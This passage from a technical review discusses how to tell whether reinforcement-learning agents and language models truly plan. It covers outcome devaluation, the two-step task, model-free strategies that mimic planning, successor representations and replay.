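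How long an experimenter has to wait depends on the kind of exploration bonus. Agents with a bonus for information gain stop exploring a random region once there is nothing more to learn, while agents with a bonus for novelty or surprise keep returning to it. If the agent adds its bonus at the moment of choice, the experimenter can turn the bonus off for the test. If training mixed the bonus with the ordinary reward, the agent's values already include it, and the better control is a sham condition that is equally novel.

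### Agents that have stopped exploring

Designers often reduce exploration as training goes on. An agent with four actions and ε at 0.1 tries each action it doesn't currently favor about once in 40 choices. With ε at 0.001, it does so about once in 4,000. If the experimenter raises the beacon's value and leaves the agent to find out, the agent with the lower ε may keep opening chests only because it never lights the beacon.

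Learning rates often shrink too. Suppose an agent values the chest at the average of everything it has received there. After 1,000 full chests worth 1 each, 100 empty ones lower the average only to 0.91, and it would take 1,000 empty ones to lower it to 0.5.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* warns that agents designed for an unchanging world may fail to adapt to any change in reward for these reasons. To address this, it adds a phase after the main test in which the agent trains from every part of the environment under the new rewards. If the agent still performs poorly after long training in this phase, it has a more basic problem than a failure to plan. It may have stopped exploring or learning, or the new task may be too hard for it.

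Language models can stop exploring even when no one lowers an exploration setting. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models 50 chances to press any of ten buttons with different average rewards. The smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%, and they tried few new buttons after the first ten presses. The consumption test avoids relying on the agent to discover a changed outcome by placing the agent directly beside it.

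### Repeating an action regardless of value

An agent may also repeat an action simply because it has done so often. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argued in 2019 that habits may work this way, growing stronger with each repetition whether or not a reward follows. On this view, a habit doesn't need a cached value.

A simple version adds a second term to the softmax rule:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β(v(A) − v(B)) + κ(h(A) − h(B))

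Here h is the share of past choices that went to each action, and κ sets how strongly the agent tends to repeat past choices. Let β and κ both be 2, and let devaluation cut the value of A from 1 to 0 while the value of B stays at 1.

| A's share of past choices | Value term | Repetition term | P(A) after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −2 | +1.6 | 40% |
| 50% | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| 10% | −2 | −1.6 | 3% |

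The agent in the first row uses its knowledge of the outcome as fully as the other two, but an experimenter could easily mistake it for an insensitive agent. The experimenter can separate the effects of value and repetition by controlling which actions are available in training, so that some agents mostly practise A and others mostly practise B. The average of the two groups' log-odds in the table gives the effect of value (−2), and half the difference gives the effect of repetition (1.6). Giving both actions equal practice removes the bias at the start of the test, though it may build up again as the test goes on.

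There is some evidence for such a bias in people. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, had 70 participants move a character around a grid to try to collect a target number of points in four moves. A highlighted default route was among the best choices at the start of each block of 20 trials. The target then usually drifted away, making the default gradually less rewarding. A model that combined expected reward with a count of past choices explained behaviour better than the alternatives, and the strength of the bias varied considerably between people.

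The result shows that reward and repetition can be separated statistically, but it does not demonstrate habit, and the researchers did not intend it to. The default always earned at least about half the maximum reward, and participants had only six seconds to plan. Twenty-two participants reported deliberately using the default whenever the target was close enough, which is a sensible way to save effort.

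*Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* describes the opposite tendency, a bias towards alternating between responses, which can be as inflexible as repetition. After a devaluation phase spent opening chests, an agent with this bias might turn to the torch only because it is different.

For a language model, the record of past actions in its prompt can have the same effect as practice. Schmied and colleagues wrote histories in which one button appeared up to 100 extra times. The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Current agents are far more capable than either model, so the figures are less useful than the method, which is to vary how often the key appears in the history while keeping the stated values the same.

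### One run of a language model is not enough

A language model usually picks each token at random from a set of probabilities. Its sampling temperature, the reciprocal of inverse temperature, controls how random the picks are. Early choices can then shape later ones. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024), models chose repeatedly between two actions with the same average reward, and overwhelmingly settled on one of them arbitrarily. An experimenter who ran such a model once before devaluation and once after might see its preference reverse completely by chance. Because choices within a run are not independent observations, the experimenter should compare whole runs.

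Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, doesn't remove all the randomness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied at temperature 0 because of rounding and how servers group requests. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other.

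Temperature can also change how capable the agent is. One model in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0. By contrast, *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that taking the most probable token generally beat sampling on the tasks they tried. A devaluation test at temperature 0 may therefore measure a more or less capable agent than the one people use.

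### Withholding one sentence

A small change in the instructions can make an agent explore more even when no outcome has changed in value. *DetourBench* (2026) gave four models 40 problems that required them to look up the right records within a limited number of steps. One version of each problem included a sentence pointing to a view of the records as they stood on a particular date, while the other omitted the sentence but kept the view available. Each model attempted each version three times.

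In the 176 matched pairs of runs where the model succeeded both with and without the sentence, withholding it raised out-of-scope reads from 0.91 to 2.72 per run. Across all runs, out-of-scope reads rose by 2.9 and the success rate fell by 41 percentage points. The models were probably searching for what the sentence would have told them, since they had no new reason to value irrelevant records.

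An edit that devalues an outcome could accidentally cause exploration. If "Chests are now worth 0 points" replaces a sentence that says where the beacon is, the model may pick up the key while looking for the beacon. The experimenter should add the new information without removing directions that the model was using.

The repeated attempts also show why an average can mislead. Without the sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in similar shares of runs (38% and 42%), but DeepSeek solved only 8% of the problems all three times, while Claude solved 40%. Similarly, an agent that fetches the worthless key in 40% of runs might do so at random in every maze, or every time in 40% of the mazes. Random choice can't explain the second pattern, so the experimenter should look for what those mazes have in common.

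### Comparing the agent with an equally noisy planner

Researchers should test a reinforcement-learning agent twice, once with it always choosing its highest-valued action and once with its usual randomness, because either test can miss a change in value. Suppose devaluation lowers the value of action A from 1 to 0.6 while action B is worth 0.5. A greedy agent chooses A every time before and after devaluation, whereas a softmax agent with an inverse temperature (β) of 2 goes from choosing A 73% of the time to 55%. But if A and B are almost equal, a change of only 0.02 can flip every greedy choice while shifting the softmax agent's choices by about one percentage point.

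An agent tested greedily in a fixed maze may also be only replaying a memorised sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) found that an agent which memorised sequences in Atari games did much worse once the games became slightly random. It recommended "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the agent's previous move in place of its new one. If an experimenter adds such randomness, the control agents need the same amount, or the disruption of a memorised sequence will be mistaken for an effect of devaluation.

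Reporting the probability of each action is also better than reporting a single choice. Many reinforcement-learning agents output these probabilities directly. With a language model that reasons before acting, the probability of the final action token is misleading because the written reasoning has usually already determined the action. Arghal and colleagues found that this probability approached 1, so they ran the model ten times in each maze at temperature 0.7 and counted how often it took each action.

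Comparing the observed probability with a perfect planner's is too strict a test for a noisy agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead finds the inverse temperature at which a noisy planner best predicts the agent's behaviour, and measures how much better that planner predicts it than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting planner gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse would score 0.69 if it always went towards the cheese or always ran away from it, so an experimenter has to check the direction separately.

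For a devaluation test, the experimenter should estimate the noise from other choices. If the agent chooses between two unrelated objects worth 1 and 0.5, and takes the better one 62% of the time, β is about 1. If A and B were both worth 1 before A was devalued to 0, a planner with that β would now choose A 27% of the time, and a caching agent would still choose it 50% of the time. An observed rate of 29% would fit the planner, and 48% would fit the caching agent. A rate of 38% might reflect incomplete devaluation or a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

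Researchers should estimate β from choices other than the devaluation choices. Otherwise, a caching agent that chose A 48% of the time would fit the model of a very noisy planner. These other choices should be about as difficult as the one between A and B, since an agent may be noisier when the route is longer.

A matching planner is harder to build for a language model, but simple scripted strategies can serve as a baseline. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated proteins. On one set of proteins, three of the models used 75–94% of their measurements on candidates they had already chosen to measure. Two scripted strategies that also had to guess which candidates would work used 24–38% on repeats, under the same noise and measurement limit, and made better final choices.

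The models kept returning to old candidates largely because they ran short of new ones to try. Giving them a running summary of their results changed the re-testing rate by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced it in all three models. A language model that keeps fetching a worthless key may also not know what else to do, so the experimenter should tell it plainly what else is available before treating its persistence as a habit.

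## Model-free strategies that look like planning in sequential choice tasks

A devaluation test usually gives one comparison per agent, because an agent that has learned that chests are empty can't easily unlearn it. Researchers who want many measurements from each subject often use the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and others published in 2011. The value of the outcomes changes slightly on every trial, and the experimenter checks whether the agent's next choice reflects the change. But an agent that doesn't predict the results of its actions can still show the pattern that is supposed to reveal planning.

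### How the two-step task works

On each trial, the agent first chooses between actions A and B. Action A usually leads to one room (say, a red one) and action B to another (a blue one), but on 30% of trials a rare transition takes the agent to the other room. In each room it chooses between two further actions, each of which may bring a reward. The chances of reward for these four actions drift between 25% and 75%, so the agent has to keep learning.

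Suppose the agent chooses A, lands in the blue room through a rare transition and gets a reward. A learner that credits the reward to its first action will choose A again. A planner will raise its estimate of the blue room's value and switch to B, which usually leads there.

After a reward, the simple learner repeats its first choice whatever the transition was, while the planner repeats its choice after a common transition and switches after a rare one. Researchers treat this statistical interaction between reward and transition as the signature of planning. They measure it with the stay probability, which is how often the agent makes the same first choice on the next trial.

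The logic resembles that of revaluation, since the reward changes the value of the blue room on a trial when the agent did not choose B. But there is no extinction test, so the agent keeps receiving rewards and can learn other things from them over many trials.

### A plain model-free learner shows the signature

The original task gives an agent little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-free learner earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and a planner on 55.7%. Neither did reliably better than an agent that picked A or B at random and learned only what to do in each room.

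Animals tend to abandon demanding strategies that bring no benefit, so the researchers also studied a simplified task in which planning helps more. Common transitions occur on 80% of trials, and each room offers only one action. One room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The model-free learner earned a reward on 59.4% of trials and the planner on 64.9%. Even an agent that always chose the action most likely to lead to the better room would earn a reward on only 68% of trials, because rare transitions would sometimes take it to the worse one.

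As an unwelcome side effect, the simplification produced a clear interaction between reward and transition in the model-free learner's choices (p < 10⁻¹⁰), even though the learner's updates did not depend on which room it had reached. After each trial, it moved the value of its first action towards 1 if it got a reward and towards 0 if it didn't.

The explanation lies in the values that the learner already held when the trial began. Call a first choice correct if it usually leads to the better room. Correct and incorrect choices tend to produce different events:

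| First choice | Common transition, reward | Common transition, no reward | Rare transition, reward | Rare transition, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| Incorrect | 16% | 64% | 16% | 4% |

A learner with a reward rate of 0.594 must be choosing correctly on about 76% of trials. Its first choice was correct on 93% of rewarded trials with a common transition, but on only 44% of rewarded trials with a rare transition.

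The learner mostly chooses correctly when it already strongly prefers the right action. It is more likely to choose incorrectly when it values the two actions about equally, or when the random part of its choice rule picks the action it values less. After a rewarded rare transition, then, the learner is less likely to repeat its choice because it probably had a weaker preference for that action before the reward. The transition did not affect how it learned from the reward.

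The false signature also appeared when the chances of reward drifted, and when they stayed at 80% and 20%. It vanished when the chance of reward stayed at 50% in both rooms. On the original task it was so small that Akam and colleagues don't think it undermines the analyses in studies of people.

A correction that other researchers had proposed earlier works well. The usual regression uses the reward, the transition and their interaction to predict whether the agent will repeat its last choice. Akam and colleagues added a predictor for whether that choice was correct. The interaction was then no longer significant for the model-free learner (p = 0.67) but remained significant for the planner (p < 10⁻¹²), though it was about a third smaller. When the chances of reward drifted, the extra predictor also had to reflect how much better the correct room was. The experimenter sets these chances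 and so can calculate the difference, even though the agent never sees them.

### Using the last reward as a cue

Two other strategies pass the corrected analysis without planning. Both work because a reward in one room is a sign that the room is currently the better one.

A reward-as-cue agent treats how the last trial ended as part of its present situation. That trial ended in either the red room or the blue room, with or without a reward, which gives four possibilities. For each one, the agent learns separate values for A and B by ordinary model-free learning. With enough practice, it learns to choose B after a reward in the blue room, much as a rat might learn to press a lever when a light is on. These values stay the same when the rooms swap.

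A latent-state agent estimates a hidden (latent) fact about the task, which is which room is currently better. After every trial, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each room is the better one, allowing for a small chance that the rooms have just swapped. It then follows a fixed rule, choosing A if the red room is probably better and B if the blue one is, without calculating where A and B lead.

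The table below shows the earlier rewarded trial, in which A led to the blue room, step by step. It uses the simplified task, with all values starting at 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Strategy | Effect of the reward | Next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model-free | A rises from 0.50 to 0.75, B stays at 0.50 | A |
| Planning | The blue room rises to 0.75, so A is worth 0.55 and B 0.70 | B |
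| Reward-as-cue | The situation is now "reward in the blue room", where B has the higher learned value | B |
| Latent-state | The probability that the blue room is better rises from 50% to 79% | B |

Three of the four strategies switch, and only one of them plans.

A single unrewarded trial can distinguish the reward-as-cue agent from the planner and the latent-state agent. Suppose the red room has been good for a while, so that the planner values it at 0.9 and the blue room at 0.1, and the latent-state agent is 95% sure that the red room is better. Action A then leads to the red room, but there is no reward. The reward-as-cue agent switches to B on the next trial because its choice depends only on the last trial. The other two stay with A.

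After three such failures, the latent-state agent's confidence in the red room has fallen to 22%, so it switches. The planner now values the red room at 0.11 but still slightly prefers A, because it hasn't visited the blue room and so has no reason to raise that room's value. This difference comes from the agents' information about the rewards, however. A planner whose model included the rooms swapping rewards would also infer that the blue room had improved.

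In the simulations, the reward-as-cue agent earned more than the plain model-free learners on the simplified task, and the latent-state agent did about as well as the planner. Training for reward therefore favors these strategies. An agent needs long practice to find them, because the pattern becomes apparent only after the rooms have swapped several times. People usually do about 200 trials after hearing how the task works, so they are unlikely to rely on such strategies. An artificial agent may train for far longer, so its success on the task is weaker evidence of planning.

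Akam and colleagues describe latent-state strategies as falling between model-free learning and planning, like successor representations, which store predictions of future states without searching step by step. Conversely, an agent that plans whole sequences of actions can be mistaken for a model-free one on this task.

### A recurrent network and its hidden strategy

These doubts apply to a well-known result with trained networks. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network with a model-free algorithm on series of related problems. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. The researchers then froze its weights and gave it new problems, and it still learned within each one, because its activity carried information from trial to trial. (Freezing the weights of such an agent before an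 extinction test therefore doesn't stop it from learning during the test.)

The trained network showed the planning signature on the two-step task. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as model-based behaviour, which would mean that a model-free training algorithm had produced a model-based policy.

One of their simpler experiments suggests another possibility. The network had to choose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of reward. It found the better option faster if the two chances had always added up to 1 in training than if they had been unrelated. It had evidently learned that a lower chance of reward for one option meant a higher chance for the other, and a latent-state agent uses the same kind of regularity.

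In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the two-step task and fitted four families of strategy to the networks' choice probabilities: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state predictions matched what the networks did on individual trials. The networks' internal activity also grew closer to a latent-state pattern with training.

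*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers and a colleague, supports this reading. It found that such a network's strategy is closer to Bayesian inference about the hidden state than to model-based reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that the signature alone misled earlier readers, but it doesn't completely rule out planning. An agent could infer which room is better and then use its knowledge of where A and B lead to get there. As long as the transitions never change, it would behave very much like an agent with a fixed rule.

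### Whether a network trained without a model can plan

A defender of the planning interpretation can fairly reply that a model-free training algorithm may still produce a policy that plans. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) argue for something close to this in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. They used a model-free algorithm to train recurrent networks to survive in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only a small window of the landscape and must find food and water, sleep and avoid predators.

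In new landscapes, with their weights frozen, the agents first explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes. They preferred patches where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators. Networks without recurrent memory did much worse.

The researchers call this behaviour planning-like, which seems about right. Returning directly to a remembered place requires memory and a sense of direction, but the agent doesn't have to predict what each action will do. Some of the agents were also trained to report their own position, so their sense of place did not come from reward alone.

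Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked for plans inside the network by training simple decoders to predict the agent's future position from the network's current activity. This method is sensible, but success would be ambiguous, because a decoder could also predict the position of an agent that follows the same route out of habit and never compares alternatives. It would be more convincing if a newly blocked path made the agent choose a different patch before it reached the obstacle.

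Another study from Kanaka Rajan's laboratory, which also produced ForageWorld, shows how misleading behaviour can be. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models, to choose the best action in unfamiliar mazes after seeing a record of someone else's exploration. Training was supervised, so the network learned from correct answers rather than from reward. In over 60% of grid-maze tests, it took shortcuts that were not in the record, compared with 2% for random choice.

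The network still chose correctly when Fang and Rajan prevented it from consulting the steps between its position and the goal at the moment of decision. A planner has to consult those steps, so shortcuts like these can look like planning without depending on it. In the grid, the network seemed to work out the direction of the goal and move that way. In branching mazes, it had marked the squares on the route to the reward while reading the record, and then checked whether its current position was among them.

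The network's strategy also did not appear to follow a standard model-free method. In the branching mazes, the researchers could read the value of a position from the network's activity only within two or three steps of the reward, which is not enough to guide the whole route. Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy is neither model-based nor model-free. They suggest that training might produce more conventional planning in other settings, so their result doesn't settle what the recurrent networks do.

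In the clearest case of planning by a network trained with a model-free algorithm, the designers supplied the simulator. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes a recurrent network that can take "mental" actions, such as simulating a future move, as well as physical ones. Each mental action slightly reduces the reward and returns information that the network can use in its next decision. Through model-free training, the network learns when a simulation is worth this penalty, and therefore when to plan.

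A single network can show both model-based and model-free choice patterns. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (2024) describes a network with two pathways, in which training pushes the lower pathway towards a simple default policy while the upper one departs from that default to reach goals. On the two-step task, the upper pathway's choices match the model-based pattern and the lower pathway's match the model-free one. Finding both patterns is therefore not enough to infer two separate learning algorithms.

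### Language models and spaceships

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave language models the two-step task as a story. The model chose a spaceship to planet X or Y, arrived at the intended planet 70% of the time, and traded with one of two aliens for treasure or junk. It made 20 journeys, with a record of the earlier ones in its prompt. The full benchmark covered 35 models and seven psychology experiments.

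The "model-basedness" score was the size of the interaction between reward and transition in a regression on stay probabilities. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4 scored well above the average person. In tests on five models, prompting a model to break the problem into steps raised the combined score by 65%, and prompting it to step back and identify the general principles raised it by 119%.

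All of these models are from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. A more lasting weakness is that the measure's regression has no predictor for correct choices, though this probably matters little with 70% common transitions, as in the original task. The story's wording matters more, because each spaceship has the same name as the planet it usually reaches.

Suppose the model boarded the ship to planet Y but, in a rare transition, arrived at planet X and found treasure. If it always chooses the ship to the planet where it last found treasure, it will now switch to the ship to X, as a planner would. The model needs no practice to acquire this reward-as-cue strategy because the matching names are in the prompt.

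Choosing a ship by name could count as a simple form of planning, because the name indicates where the ship goes. Giving the ships names unrelated to their destinations, such as "the green ship", would help settle this. The model would then have to work out from the record where each ship usually goes, and would probably need more than 20 journeys to do so.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader objection to inferring an agent's strategy from two-step results. It examines Centaur, a version of the Llama 3.1 language model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on the two-step task well, and in simulations it reproduces the human mixture of model-based and model-free behaviour. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that matching people's output is no evidence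 that the model reaches it by the same process, and they call this mistaken inference the "ascription fallacy".

To support the argument, the researchers tested five general-purpose models that had no special training on human choices but could look up information about the task's rewards. They scored each model on how much probability it gave to the choices a person had made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.693.

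| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Five general models with retrieved task information | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Standard cognitive model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 |

When the researchers removed the current trial's reward from the information the models could look up, two models' scores rose to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the score for guessing. Much of the fit therefore came from information the researchers had supplied. The comparison with Centaur is only approximate, because the researchers estimated the general models' probabilities from repeated answers but took Centaur's directly from the model.

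The experiment measures how well models predict people's choices, not whether a model plans its own, so it doesn't refute the CogBench scores. The same concern applies to those scores, though, because several processes can produce the same choices. Da Pelo and colleagues are less persuasive when they give Centaur no credit for model-based evaluation because it has no explicit representation of the transition probabilities. A trained network might represent them in its activity even if no designer built in a table, and only tests of the network itself can show whether it does.

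### Changing the transitions

The most direct way to distinguish a planner from an agent with a fixed rule is to change where the first actions lead. A planner's preference for B over A depends on both the rooms' values and the transitions:

value(B) − value(A) = (2p − 1) × (value of blue room − value of red room)

Here p is the probability of the original pairing, in which A leads to the red room and B to the blue one. The reward-as-cue and latent-state strategies do not use p. The next table shows what each agent should do after being rewarded in the blue room, as in the earlier example, once it has had time to learn the new transitions.

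| Probability of the original pairing | Planner's value for A | Planner's value for B | Planner prefers | Agent with a fixed rule prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.70 | B | B |
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.625 | Neither | B |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.55 | A | B |

The bottom row, where the transitions have reversed, gives the sharpest test because the two kinds of agent make opposite choices. The middle row is also useful because a planner should become indifferent while its other behaviour stays normal.

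A planner can fail this test if it hasn't noticed the change. The experimenter should let the agent make many trips under the new transitions with the rewards switched off, then check what it has learned. If the agent is a language model, for example, the experimenter can ask it where each ship now usually goes. The experimenter can then place the agent directly in the blue room, give it a reward there, and offer it the choice between A and B. Because the agent made no first choice before that reward, the values it held at the start of a trial can't produce a false signature.

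The rewardless trips could also disturb a latent-state agent, which would treat each missing reward as evidence about the rooms. Visiting both rooms equally often would largely balance this out, and a control agent could make the same trips under the original transitions.

Akam and colleagues suggest building reversals of the transitions into the task itself. The task is then much harder for an agent with a fixed rule, because the agent must track which room is better and which action leads there, and combine the two. But a large network with enough training might learn all four combinations and the right response to each. A reversal absent from training is therefore a stronger test, provided the agent can learn about it at all. Frequent reversals can also weaken the signature of planning, the interaction between reward and transition, in a real planner. When the simulated planner updated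 its transition estimates very quickly, this interaction became much smaller than the separate effects of reward and transition.

### Comparing fitted strategies

Experimenters can also fit several strategies to an agent's choices and see which predicts them best. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, this method distinguished the planner from the latent-state agent when the usual regressions could not. The differences in fit were small, especially on the original task, and the researchers had 100,000 simulated trials per agent. They warn that real subjects provide far fewer trials and may mix strategies.

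Artificial agents make these strategies easier to tell apart because they can supply as many trials as necessary. A sensible first step is to simulate data from every candidate strategy and confirm that the fitting procedure identifies the right one. The analysis should also compare predictions on individual trials, because two families of strategies fitted the choices of Ji-An and Mattar's recurrent networks well overall, but only one fitted them in detail.

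The best-fitting strategy among those compared may still be wrong. Ji-An and colleagues compared more than 30 standard models of animal choice with small recurrent networks, many with only one to four units, which they trained to predict each animal's choices. The networks predicted better than any of the standard models in every animal dataset, including one from 17 mice on a task with reversing transitions. On simulated data, they predicted as well as the strategy that had generated the choices, so their advantage on animal data probably did not come only from their flexibility.

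The small networks typically needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the standard models, and a simulated agent can easily produce that many. An experimenter could fit a small network alongside the planning and latent-state models. If the network predicts the agent's choices clearly better than either, the agent is doing something that neither model captures, and the experimenter shouldn't call the agent a planner just because the planning model fit better than the others.

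## Adapting to new rewards without planning: successor representations, replay and goal inputs

A single devaluation test with learning switched off gives an agent no chance to learn a strategy like reward-as-cue, which takes many trials. But the agent can still pass this test without predicting the results of its actions when it chooses. It may have stored long-run predictions during training, updated its values between devaluation and test, or learned to respond to an input that describes what is currently valuable.

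### Storing where each state leads

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table of predictions. For each state (or situation) s, it holds a number M(s,s′), which is how often the agent can expect to be in state s′ from now on, with later visits counting for less. The agent separately learns R(s′), the reward in each state, and combines the two:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) · R(s′)

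The sum runs over all states s′. Carvalho and colleagues contrast this kind of stored prediction with a predictive model. Given enough time, an agent can run a model forward to answer almost any question about the future. With a stored prediction, it can answer only certain questions, but almost instantly.

The agent can learn the table with a rule much like Q-learning, except that it counts visits instead of rewards:

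M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α [ 1ₛ + γ M(s′,·) − M(s,·) ]

Here s′ is the state that followed s, α is the learning rate, and 1ₛ is a row of zeros except for a 1 at state s, because the current visit to s counts. The rule changes only the row for the state the agent has just left.

Suppose the key-and-chest agent passes through three states in training. It picks up the key, stands at the chest, and then has the chest open in front of it, which is worth 1 point. With γ at 0.9, the finished table looks like this:

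| Starting from | Key picked up | At the chest | Chest open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key picked up | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| At the chest | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Chest open | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Picking up the key is therefore worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The agent fetches the key because the alternative, a torch, is worth 0.5.

If the experimenter now starts the agent at the chest and lets it find that an open chest is worth 0, R for that state falls to 0. One multiplication then gives the new value of picking up the key, 0.81 × 0 = 0, so the agent goes for the torch on its first test run and passes the devaluation test.

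Now suppose the chest is worth the same but someone changes the lock. The agent starts at the chest again, finds that the key no longer turns, and the run ends there. The middle row of the table changes, so the agent no longer expects the chest to open when it is standing there. But the agent hasn't picked up the key since the change, so the top row stays the same and the agent still values picking up the key at 0.81.

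| Change | Value of the key, from stored predictions | Value of the key, from planning | Choice from stored predictions | Choice from planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.81 | Key | Key |
| Open chest worth 0 | 0 | 0 | Torch | Torch |
| New lock | 0.81 | 0 | Key | Torch |

The first change is a reward revaluation, and the second is a transition revaluation. They make the key equally useless, so comparing an agent's responses to them is a good way to distinguish stored predictions from planning.

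Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, found the same pattern in simulated mazes. An agent with a successor representation first explored a maze at random. After it learned of a new reward by being placed on it, the agent could immediately take the shortest path there from the maze's start. But when it learned of a barrier only from the adjacent square, it kept heading toward the barrier. Russek and colleagues found no settings that let it pass the barrier test.

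The table also depends on the agent's past behavior. Suppose the agent almost never entered a side room because it was empty. If the experimenter then puts 10 points there and teaches the agent about them inside the room, the predicted number of visits from the start is still close to 0, so the points barely affect the agent's choice. Russek and colleagues call this policy revaluation. It can mislead an experimenter who raises an outcome's value to avoid confusion with a general loss of motivation, since an agent that readily abandons a worthless chest may ignore a newly valuable outcome that it seldom reached in training.

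Passing a transition revaluation doesn't prove full planning either. Russek and colleagues also simulated an agent that rebuilt its successor table from single-step transitions before each choice, but based the table on its existing policy. That agent got around the barrier but failed the policy revaluation.

### What people do after each kind of change

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out that researchers had traditionally taken success after a change in either rewards or transitions as a sign of model-based learning. Ida Momennejad and others compared the two kinds of change directly in 2017. In each of 20 short games, 58 people watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and rated which opening picture led to more reward. They then saw only the later pictures. In some games the two final rewards were swapped, in others the links between the second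 and third pictures were swapped, and in the rest nothing changed. Either swap reverses which opening picture is better.

People's ratings shifted more after the rewards were swapped than after the links were (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). But they also shifted much more after the links were swapped than after no change (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001), which could not happen in an agent that relied only on a successor representation. The researchers concluded that people combine stored predictions with some planning.

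Another explanation is that people plan, but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. The researchers tested this in a second experiment, in which 88 people chose routes through the rooms of a castle. It included a policy revaluation, which changes only the size of a reward. People adapted to it about as well as to new links (p = 0.58) but less well than to the ordinary reward revaluation (p = 0.0043), which slow learning about links can't explain.

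The newest experiment came out differently. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) had 130 light drinkers search a virtual apartment for cash, as part of a larger study of 520 people. The participants adapted well to new rewards. After the links changed, they switched paths no more often than in a control condition where switching was a mistake (p = 0.855). These two findings fit the successor representation even better than the earlier results did, but the participants also adapted to the policy revaluation, about as well as to the ordinary one (p = 0.19).

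Musial and colleagues suggest that people may store predictions about where they would end up if they chose at random, which would include places they seldom go. A model of this kind fitted participants' choices slightly better than a planner that learns links slowly, but the researchers say their data can't clearly distinguish the two. The response times don't settle the question, because Musial's participants were faster after a change in links than after a change in rewards, while Momennejad's were slower.

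An experimenter can test for slow learning more directly in an artificial agent by putting it at the chest with the key and checking whether it still tries the lock. If it no longer does, but still fetches the key from the start of the maze, it has learned the new transition but isn't using it. An agent may also appear to pass the transition test only because a lower value has spread from the chest to the key through shared features.

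### Updating values between the phases

Caching agents can also adapt through replay, which means learning again from stored experience while not acting. Suppose the agent has learned that standing at the chest is worth 0, and then replays an old memory of picking up the key and arriving at the chest. The Q-learning update is the same as for a real trip, and it lowers the value of fetching the key. After a few replays, the agent prefers the alternative before the test has begun. Richard Sutton's Dyna method works this way, with either stored memories or experiences that a learned model generates. When a model generates the experiences, the training algorithm is model-based, but the trained policy still chooses by looking up stored values.

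Gershman and colleagues looked for signs of replay in people. Participants first learned that button A led to a green screen and button B to a blue one. They then chose between the buttons alone, where A paid 2 cents and B paid 1, and nearly all came to prefer A. Next they made choices only on the coloured screens, where green paid 1 or 2 cents and blue paid 10 or 25. Finally, they chose between A and B again, without seeing what they earned.

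Some participants also had to count high-pitched tones during one of the stages, to keep their minds busy. The table shows how often people chose B at the end. Before learning about the later rewards, the groups had chosen B 8–17% of the time.

| Experiment | Condition | Final choices of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tones | 56% |
| 1 | Tones while learning the later rewards | 41% |
| 2 | No tones, 30 learning trials | 53% |
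| 2 | Tones, 30 learning trials | 33% |
| 2 | No tones, 50 learning trials | 45% |
| 2 | Tones, 50 learning trials | 54% |
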